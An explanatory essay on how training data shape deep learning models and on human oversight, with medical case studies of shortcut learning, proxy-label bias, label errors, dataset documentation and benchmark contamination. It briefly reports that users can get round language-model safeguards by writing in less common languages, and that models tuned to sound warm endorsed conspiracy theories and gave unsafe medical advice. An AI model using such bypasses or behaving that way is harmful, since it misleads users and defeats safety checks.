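# Visible training data, opaque outputs and human oversight of deep learning systems

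## How training data shape a model, and what human oversight is

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers collect the examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a very large mathematical function until its outputs fit them. Hospitals, lenders and public agencies use systems built this way, as do the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. The examples largely determine what a system does well and badly, but outsiders can seldom inspect them. The system also tends to give answers without reasons that anyone could check. Both facts matter to the people accountable for the results, and proposals to address them start from how a model comes to behave as it does.

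### From labelled scans to a test score

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates oversight with a tool that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. (The figures below are invented.) The developers gather 50,000 past scans, and radiologists give each one a label, "bleeding" or "no bleeding". The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. The network takes in a scan as a grid of brightness values and outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which the developers read as the probability of bleeding. The weights, which make up nearly all of the model's parameters, start out random, so the outputs are worthless at first.

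Training changes the weights. The procedure runs a labelled scan through the network and measures the error with a loss function, a formula whose value grows as the output moves away from the label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the radiologist marked a bleed and the network put out 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; an output of 0.9 would have brought it down to about 0.11. The procedure then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

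new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

It repeats this across the scans many times. Nobody tells the network what blood looks like. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in image models, the first layers may come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into complex patterns such as faces. The network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss on the examples, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a sign of bleeding.

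Developers might fit the weights on only 40,000 of the 50,000 scans, the training data. They use another 5,000, the validation data, to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop. Because they keep the version that does best on those scans, its score on them is likely to be too high, so they score the finished model once on the last 5,000, the test data. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as an estimate of how well the system will handle new cases of the kind it is meant for, which is what makes it valuable to a user.

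The estimate is only good if later cases resemble the test cases. If the hospital buys a new scanner, or starts using the tool on children when the original scans came from adults, the data behind the model differ from the cases it is used on. This difference is called distribution shift. The test score does not measure how much performance will drop as a result. Language models have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and that users can sometimes get round safeguards by writing in one of those languages.

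### How a large language model differs

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also gets its parameters by lowering a loss, but its training data come in stages and from very different sources. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. The right answer is the word that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. This stage takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has broad information but no particular tendency to give helpful answers.

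Developers then fine-tune the model. They may continue training it on a smaller, curated dataset, such as radiology images, to improve its performance in one field. They may also reward the kinds of answers that human judges preferred, or answers that a program verifies as correct, as in mathematics and coding. Some of the training data at this stage are synthetic, meaning an algorithm or another model produced them. In distillation, for example, developers train a smaller model directly on the outputs of a larger one.

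"Training data" here means all the material used to train a model, including material for later fine-tuning, which a second company sometimes does. Different people make this material for different purposes. A developer could describe its web text in detail and leave out the human judgements and synthetic examples that did much to shape the finished product.

### Why the parameters do not read as reasons

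Earlier AI systems were easier to inspect, at least in principle. The expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s ran on written rules, and engineers could print a trace of the rules behind a conclusion. But Preece and colleagues recall that developers found the traces hard to interpret, and that end users mostly could not follow them because the steps looked nothing like a specialist's reasoning.

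A neural network has no written rules to print. A lender's rule might read "decline if debts exceed 40 percent of income"; a weight reads 0.0137, and means nothing apart from the other weights around it. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters and spread what they represent across many units at once, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A developer can publish every weight and leave a radiologist no wiser about why the tool flagged this scan. Researchers have built techniques for interpreting the internals, but these rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead if people use them wrongly. (Secrecy and sheer lack of expertise can also keep someone from the grounds of an output, so the parameters are not the only source of opacity.)

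### Who needs to see what

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without saying for whom. They list six roles: people who create the system, operate it, make decisions with it, are affected by those decisions, supplied personal data used to train it, or examine it afterwards. Four people matter most for oversight, and a loan application involves all four.

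The overseer is the person who acts on an output. A loan officer given a risk score has to decide whether to accept it, override it or refer the case to a superior, and may have to justify the choice later. But Tomsett and colleagues point out that the employee who deals with the customer may only pass on a decision whose logic senior staff settled beforehand. In that case, the senior staff are the ones deciding.

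The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, here the lender. It decides whether to buy the system, which applicants to use it on, what limits to set and when to withdraw it, and each decision covers thousands of cases at a time.

An applicant who is refused a loan has to decide whether to accept the refusal, correct a mistake in the file, contest the decision or change something before applying again. Applicants usually know little about AI. *Information That Matters* (2024) collects the questions novices ask about decision systems, and finds that information about the intention behind a system is also relevant to them. No account of the system's internals will supply that information. Applicants' interests can also conflict with the lender's, since a lender may worry that applicants who understand the score will learn to game it.

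An auditor or regulator needs formal, rigorous documentation to decide whether the system meets the law and whether to demand changes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this formality may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. *Explanation for Whom?* observes that a developer and a regulator can study the same chart of which inputs mattered most and still disagree about whether it explains anything.

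This list omits developers because they already hold the data. People whose records were used in training have separate claims, mainly to privacy and deletion, but they do not oversee the outputs.

### Human oversight and automation bias

Human oversight, as the term is used here, is a person's ability to notice a wrong or unsuitable output and to correct, reject or stop it. Having a person nearby is not enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the reduction of risk as the main purpose of oversight and set out four conditions that the person must meet:

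- Causal power: they can actually change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is not required.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep their attention on the job.
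- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

A radiologist who is conscientious, well rested and free to reject the tool's findings might still fail as an overseer if they can't tell a good finding from a bad one. Visible training data and checkable outputs are both attempts to provide this epistemic access, but neither gives overseers a way to stop the system or more time for each patient.

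Gaube and colleagues use a wider definition. They define oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when needed, often with the work spread over several people, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become fewer and less severe. They separate at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, a designer watches results over many patients for drift, a change in performance over time, and eventually retrains the model. In compliance oversight, a hospital officer uses patient reports to order a retraining. Sterz and colleagues would not count monitoring a system's performance as part of oversight itself. The wider definition is more useful here because some errors appear only across many cases. A radiologist can be right to accept each of twenty plausible findings and still have no way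 to notice that the tool misses more bleeds than it did last year.

Critics doubt that oversight works even when organisations provide for it, because people overlook wrong outputs and override correct ones. Sterz and colleagues also discuss an objection from earlier critics that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, who then have to supervise them.

The best-known failure of oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. To separate this bias from ordinary mistakes, researchers can count the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then gave up that judgement after seeing a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes this measure, which it takes from an earlier review.

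The strength of automation bias depends a good deal on who is checking and how much effort a correction takes. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable attitude toward AI. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online gig workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find the bias used domain experts on tasks from their own field, and where experts on realistic tasks did show it, the evidence was much weaker. The studies are few and their results mixed, but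 they give some reason not to assume that specialists at work defer to a machine as readily as gig workers on unfamiliar tasks.

### The case for data visibility

Data visibility is the degree to which someone outside the development team can learn the scope, type and quality of the training data. Scope means which people, places and sources the data cover, and quality means how accurate and representative they are for a given use. The argument that users should have this visibility has four premises.

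1. A model's errors depend on its training data.
2. Outputs and headline test scores do not show this dependence.
3. Facts about the scope, type and quality of the data do show it, at least in part.
4. The people responsible for using the system can understand those facts and act on them.

The first premise, that training data shape a model, has wide support. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) write in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that the behaviour of machine learning systems follows fundamentally from the nature of their training data. The premise does not need to be that strong. Behaviour also depends on what developers choose to reward and the setting in which people use the system.

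To illustrate the second premise, suppose the CT tool gets 95 percent of 900 adult scans right and 60 percent of 100 children's scans. Its headline score is 91.5 percent, which would badly mislead a children's hospital that relied on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Benchmark results can also be inflated by test material too close to the training data, a problem that *Training Data Transparency in AI* points to. Yacine Jernite wrote this 2023 memo for Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Someone who trusts testing can fairly reply that these cases call for finer and more local tests,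 since the premise concerns headline scores and leaves open what a thorough test would reveal.

Some direct evidence supports the third premise. Researchers have kept models from acquiring certain dangerous knowledge about, for example, biological threats by filtering it out of the training data. A person who knows what the developers removed therefore knows something about what the model can do. It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary errors. Hugging Face concedes that a single document can convey only limited information about a collection of millions to trillions of items.

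The fourth premise looks like the most fragile. Users are interested, since *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) reports that they ask about a system's data and performance as well as its inner workings. But Mei and colleagues warn that too much disclosure overwhelms people, and that a company can use the excess to win trust it has not earned. The premise is also more plausible for some audiences than for others. If a hospital learns that the CT tool's training data contained hardly any children, it can keep the tool out of the children's ward. A radiologist who learns the same thing can check a child's scan more carefully, but still does not know whether the tool's finding on that scan is wrong.

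The second claim, which addresses that gap, is that organisations should avoid opaque outputs because people cannot oversee what they cannot check. An output is opaque if the person who must act on it cannot find out the grounds for it in a form they can check.

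## What the scope, type and quality of training data tell about a model's errors

Information about training data helps oversight only if people can use it to predict a model's mistakes. Researchers have traced several well-known failures to the data, mostly in medicine, where they could compare a model's outputs with patients' records. The main studies date from 2018 to 2021, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of today's tools. They are still useful because they identify the causes of failures. Knowing the cause makes it possible to ask in each case whether a description of the data would have let a hospital catch the problem in time.

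### What the three terms cover

The scope of training data includes the people, places, periods, languages and sources it covers, and how much of the data comes from each. For example, "40,000 chest X-rays of adults from one New York hospital, a third of them showing pneumonia" describes a dataset's scope.

The type of data includes whether they are images or text, human-made or synthetic, and licensed, scraped or personal. It also includes how the examples got their labels and what those labels record. For example, a hospital that wants to predict illness may have only bills to train on. The bill is then a proxy label, a recorded quantity that developers use in place of what they want to predict.

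High-quality data are accurate, representative for a given use, and free of duplicates, tampering and test items. In *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, Hagendorff (2020) lists the usual technical measures, such as how many errors a dataset contains, how complete it is for the task and how current it is. He also cites surveys that found hundreds of such attributes.

Anyone with the records can check the scope and type of training data, but its quality can only be judged for a given use. For example, a collection of X-rays may include none from children, which is a fact about its scope. That gap is a serious defect for a children's hospital but makes no difference to a geriatric ward. A developer can therefore describe scope and type once for all its customers, but it can't vouch for quality to a hospital whose patients it knows nothing about.

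Several of the failures below involve a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the real question. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" therefore often show a drain, and a model can score well by finding it, but this doesn't help diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet. In experiments on two large public collections of X-rays, performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

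### Scope: the hospital instead of the disease

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on data from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested each network on new X-rays from all three sources. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

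The network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.717 on those from NIH. The one trained at NIH scored 0.750 on new NIH X-rays and 0.695 on those from Mount Sinai. A network trained on X-rays from both scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained at a single site. It scored 0.815 in Indiana. Its score of 0.931 on a mixed test set made joint training look much more helpful than the separate results did.

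The reason is the difference in pneumonia rates. The rate was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai and 1.2 percent at NIH, so in a mixed test set, the hospital an X-ray came from strongly predicts the diagnosis. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. A neural network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right on more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the image to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

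None of this proves that the pneumonia network relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, so Zech and colleagues ran a further experiment. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall rate the same. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 percent, the network scored 0.739 on a mixed test set and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9 percent and NIH 0.1 percent, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the mixed test set and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to attribute to chance.

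A buyer who saw only the figure of 0.931 would have had no reason to suspect the problem. The number of X-rays from each hospital and the share with pneumonia would have given anyone with statistical training a good reason to ask for separate scores. Those facts would not have revealed everything, though. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive held the emergency images with their colours inverted. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A description of the data could not have included it, because its writers would not have known.

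### What a positive result is worth

The share of ill people in the data also affects how much an overseer should trust a single result. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of people who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of those who are well (its specificity). The developer tests it on 1,000 scans, half of them from ill patients. A hospital then uses it on 1,000 patients, 5 percent of whom are ill.

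| Per 1,000 scans | Half are ill | 5 percent are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Ill and missed | 50 | 5 |
| Well and flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Well and cleared | 450 | 855 |
| Positive calls that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |
| Negative calls that are wrong | 50 of 500 (10%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |

The general formula for the share of positive calls that are right is:

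(sensitivity × share ill) ÷ (sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × share well)

The detector works equally well in both settings, but at the hospital about two out of three flags are false alarms. A radiologist there should treat a flag as a reason to look again, and should not conclude from a run of false alarms that the tool has broken. An all-clear is more reliable than it was in the developer's test. The hospital's managers should ask for the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of ill patients in the test data, and then redo the calculation with their own numbers. Overall accuracy won't help them, because it is 90 percent in both settings, and a tool that cleared every patient at this hospital would be right 95 percent of the time.

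The effect was large for Zech and colleagues' joint network. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each test set so that the network caught about 95 percent of the pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, 49 percent of its positive calls were right at Mount Sinai, but only 1.5 percent were right at NIH. The network was also worse at NIH at ruling out pneumonia in patients who didn't have it, but this explains very little of the drop, because even with its Mount Sinai specificity, only about 2 percent of its positive calls at NIH would have been right.

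The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one place to another, but they may not. If the ill patients in the test data were sicker than usual, the detector will probably miss a larger share of the mild cases that a clinic sees. Models that researchers built during the COVID-19 pandemic had this problem, among many others.

### COVID-19 models built from mismatched sources

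In 2020 hundreds of papers described models that used chest images to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, screened 2,212 of the studies published that year, examined the 61 that were relevant and well enough documented, and judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

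Many of the faults were in the scope of the training data. Hospitals had few COVID-19 images to share at first, so researchers took positive cases from one public collection and negative cases from another. Sixteen of the 61 papers drew their comparison group from a set of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, often without mentioning this. A model trained on adults with COVID-19 and small children without it can do very well by distinguishing adults from children. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which another team removed the lungs from the images, and a model could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and almost 1.

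One line giving the patients' ages would have been enough to expose the problem with the children. That information existed, but researchers lost it as they copied, repackaged and shared the images, sometimes under a new name. Of the 37 deep learning papers in the review, 26 did not report the demographics of the patients in their training and test sets.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset imitated the popular ones. It combined 408 positive X-rays, which a public repository had gathered from scientific publications and websites, with negative X-rays from NIH. Because all the positives came from one source and all the negatives from another, any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The models did well on new images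 from the same sources and lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. (The researchers audited hundreds of models in all, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, because randomness in training can produce quite different models from the same data.)

The researchers then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and neither did models tested only on cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. To check for shortcuts directly, the researchers swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image. In one pair, putting the positive image's marker on the negative image multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving a patient's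 shoulders to the top of the frame also raised the odds, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

### Gaps in coverage and errors for particular groups

A model may do worse for people who are rare in its training data. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists, among documented failures, chest X-ray systems that caught disease at different rates depending on patients' sex, age, race and type of insurance. In a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies warn that a system is more likely to be biased if its training data don't represent the patients it is used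 on, and that differences in scanners and protocols can also cause bias.

The clearest gap in language models' training data is in the languages covered. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* describes how the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. The researchers found that the datasets were heavily skewed toward English and Western European languages and sparsely covered Asian, African and South American ones. The audit did not measure errors, but the gap fits the weaker performance in less common languages that Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026.

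Simple counts can mislead, however. In the study by Zech and colleagues, NIH supplied more than 70 percent of the X-rays in the pooled data, yet the joint network did worse at NIH than at Mount Sinai. One likely reason is that the NIH data included only 1,353 cases of pneumonia, compared with 14,515 in the Mount Sinai data. A hospital that wanted to know how well the network had learned to recognise pneumonia in patients like its own would have needed the number of patients with pneumonia from each site, not the total number of X-rays. Even the right count can only suggest that a group is at risk of more errors, and somebody still has to measure the error.

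### Type: medical costs as a stand-in for illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used. They had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

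The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients scoring in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

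The cause was the use of spending as a proxy label for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on those who were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to how doctors and the health system treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. This would happen with any model trained on that label, whether a deep neural network or a simpler formula.

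An ordinary test on held-out records would not have found the problem, because those records would have used the same label, cost. The algorithm was close to fair by that measure. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A larger test set would only have confirmed the good result.

To measure how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the model trained on total cost.

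Doctors did not make up for the error. They received a good deal of information from the records of every patient who scored above the 55th percentile and could consider whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random at each score level would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the most predicted illness at each level would have given 26.9 percent. The doctors could correct the score, but the error was a pattern across thousands of patients that no single record would show.

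Disclosing that the label was cost would at most have prompted someone to check the algorithm against a measure of health. There was already a strong reason to do so. The use of costs was known within the industry, where the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs. Yet health systems went on relying on the algorithm. To do the check, researchers needed the patients' scores and their health records.

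### Quality: wrong labels

Labels can also be wrong. Roberts and colleagues warn that anyone could upload images to many of the public COVID-19 collections, with no assurance that the patients had the disease. Of the 32 papers in their review that used public data, they rated 27 as having an unclear risk of bias from the labels. For the Mount Sinai data, Zech and colleagues used software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports, and it counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the difference between 34.2 and 1.2 percent may therefore reflect how the two hospitals' data were labeled, although many Mount Sinai patients were also too ill to travel to the radiology department.

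Errors in test data distort the score that people use to judge a model. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, and human reviewers checked those labels. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. A model that identified every ImageNet photograph correctly would therefore score about 94 percent, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the wrong labels. If enough labels were wrong, correcting them could also change which of two models scored higher.

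The people who published the test sets didn't know about the errors, so they couldn't have disclosed them. A description of how the labels were made might have raised suspicion, but finding the errors required access to the data.

### Test questions in the training data

Another data quality problem is train-test overlap, in which test items also appear in the training data. A model can then answer from memory, and its score no longer measures how well it will handle new cases. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of problems it has not seen, and it takes a 500-problem test. If 100 of those problems were in its training data and it gets them all right, it will solve 240 of the other 400 and score 68 percent.

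Datasets can overlap by accident. Roberts and colleagues describe "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one already contained another. In another case, a team reported validating its COVID-19 model on external data, but that data included both of the datasets used to train the model. This was probably an honest mistake, and a list of each dataset's sources would have been enough to catch it.

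Language models face the problem on a much larger scale, because their developers collect text from across the web, where many tests are also published. Programming tests are especially exposed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems in which a model has to repair a real fault in a public software project. The projects' maintainers fixed these faults long ago, and anyone can read their solutions online.

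In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Overlap with training data raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can work out a model's true ability by subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

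If a developer had disclosed that its training data included public code, an outsider could have guessed that the solutions were among them. A guess of that kind does not establish which problems a particular model had seen or how much they raised its score. Nor would any description of the training data have revealed the faulty tests, which were a defect of the benchmark alone. (What developers must disclose about overlap is a question for the law on training data summaries.)

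### Whether outside testing makes disclosure unnecessary

Researchers found the worst of these failures by testing the models, not by reading descriptions of the training data, which strengthens the case for relying on tests. Zech and colleagues tried networks at other hospitals, as did DeGrave and colleagues, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with health records. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped manufacturers would carry out basic audits before a product reached a patient. Tests also measure how serious a problem is, which no description can do, and they don't require a developer to reveal trade secrets. Brady and colleagues suggest that models with poor transparency and explainability may need stronger evidence from testing, including tests at several centres. On this view, a hospital could stop asking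 for disclosure and demand more tests instead.

The usual reply is that testers can use facts about the data to decide where to look, and the cases above support this. A tester has to know what was in the training data to be sure that a test set is external, as the team that tested on its own training data found out. A tester also has to choose what to compare the outputs with. The health-risk algorithm would probably have passed at fifty more hospitals if its testers had compared its outputs with costs there.

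Some shortcuts work at other hospitals too, so testing a model there won't reveal them. Most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains, for example, so a model could use the drain as a sign of the condition at any of them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. A model could use either as a shortcut to COVID-19 wherever it correlated with the disease. They warn that external testing alone may not be enough and recommend that researchers routinely report details of patients, hospitals and image processing so that specialists can predict where shortcuts will arise.

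Anyone who has the data can look for shortcuts before a model is trained on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one kind of shortcut, such as the sharpness of the image. If such a network can separate the positive cases in a dataset from the negative ones, other models could learn the same shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset that computer scientists had put together, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The method needs the images themselves, which is far more than most developers disclose, and it finds only the shortcuts it was built to find. DeGrave and colleagues took the positive cases for their second dataset from one of the three curated datasets and the negative cases from elsewhere, and models trained on the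 combination did learn shortcuts.

That second dataset is the best evidence against the reply. DeGrave and colleagues assembled it from hospitals in a single region of Spain and knew its scope and sources in detail. They expected it to contain fewer misleading patterns than the first, but they were wrong. The performance of models trained on it fell sharply when they were tested on the first dataset. Facts about the data can therefore give false reassurance as well as useful warnings. It is also easy to see in hindsight which fact mattered. None of these studies measured how much a description of the data helps, because none compared testers who had one with testers who did not.

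Testing takes so much labelling that a hospital has a strong reason to want a description of a model's training data. Suppose a tool detects an illness that 5 percent of the hospital's patients have. Staff would have to label about 1,000 scans to find 50 ill patients. If the tool catches 45 of the 50, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. If one patient in ten is a child, the sample will include around five ill children, too few to show how well the tool works on children. A hospital can't run a large enough test for every patient group, scanner and ward, but if it knows which groups the training data left out, it can label more of their scans first.

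## Ways to describe, trace and check training data

A hospital can find out which patients a tool's training data left out only if the developer makes that information available. From least to most revealing, developers can provide a written description, statistics, a searchable copy of the data, or full access, which lets outsiders study whatever they like. Researchers have also built tools that link a single output to particular training examples, which is closer to what an overseer needs when deciding whether to accept that output. Most of these methods depend on the developer's honesty, so other researchers have looked for ways to verify developers' claims about their data.

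### Written descriptions

The best-known format is the datasheet. Manufacturers supply each electronic component with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same practice for datasets, with questions in seven sections.

| Section | What the dataset's creators explain |
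|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for whom, and who paid |
| Composition | What each item represents, how many there are, whether they are a representative sample, what the labels mean, which groups of people appear and in what proportions, and any known errors or duplicates |
| Collection process | How and when they got the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data consented |
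| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they removed, altered or labelled, and whether they kept the raw data |
| Uses | What people have used the dataset for, and which tasks it does not suit |
| Distribution | Who may have the dataset, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions |

Honest answers in the composition section would have revealed the children's X-rays in the COVID-19 datasets and the health-risk algorithm's use of cost as a label, but they would not have revealed faults the creators had missed.

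Gebru and colleagues wrote the datasheet questions mainly for people who create datasets and people who decide whether to use them. They oppose automating the process because they want creators to reflect on their choices while there is still time to change them. In trials at two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. Datasheets take time to write and can expose a company to legal risk. Gebru and colleagues also say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

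A data card is a lightweight datasheet, such as the one Google released with its Open Images collection. A data nutrition label also records less than a full datasheet. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) reports that all three formats typically serve developers who are choosing data. A model card suits a wider audience because it describes a finished model, and it can include information about the data behind it. A hospital that buys a model, for example, can't use even an excellent datasheet unless it can find out which datasets went into the product. Experts often advise developers to attach dataset documentation to their model cards, but Worth and colleagues found no research on how many do.

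Many dataset creators leave the most useful parts of the documentation blank. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that creators on public repositories most often filled in the section on uses, followed by the one on motivation. They wrote least about how they had collected and processed the data, and often wrote nothing. Yet several of the errors in medical models came from those stages, such as the way software extracted labels from radiologists' reports.

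Documentation was even thinner for products that had caused public concern. Worth and colleagues took 54 AI systems from reports of incidents between January 2022 and March 2024, and could identify the underlying model for only 25 of them. They searched for public information on ten points, including the size, sources and licences of the training data. The 25 models met two of the ten on average, and nine met none. Ten of the developers gave significant information about how they had curated their data, six about its sources, and none about its licences. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) adds that developers' claims in model cards tended to be general and impossible to verify, especially those about fine-tuning. (Lawmakers have since intervened, with a template in the EU and a list of twelve categories in California.)

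### Missing licences and lost sources

Written records can also be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the audit of fine-tuning datasets that revealed the tilt toward English, also traced the licences and sources of 1,858 datasets from 44 widely used collections. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers look for data, showed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of them. The researchers reduced this share to about 30 percent by searching the original papers and repositories.

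Some of the licences on these sites were more permissive than the real ones. The group found 432 datasets whose creators had allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and showed no licence for another 217. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data. (The 432 include datasets made with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to build competing models, and the group counted this as a non-commercial licence, although it is unclear whether the terms bind third parties.)

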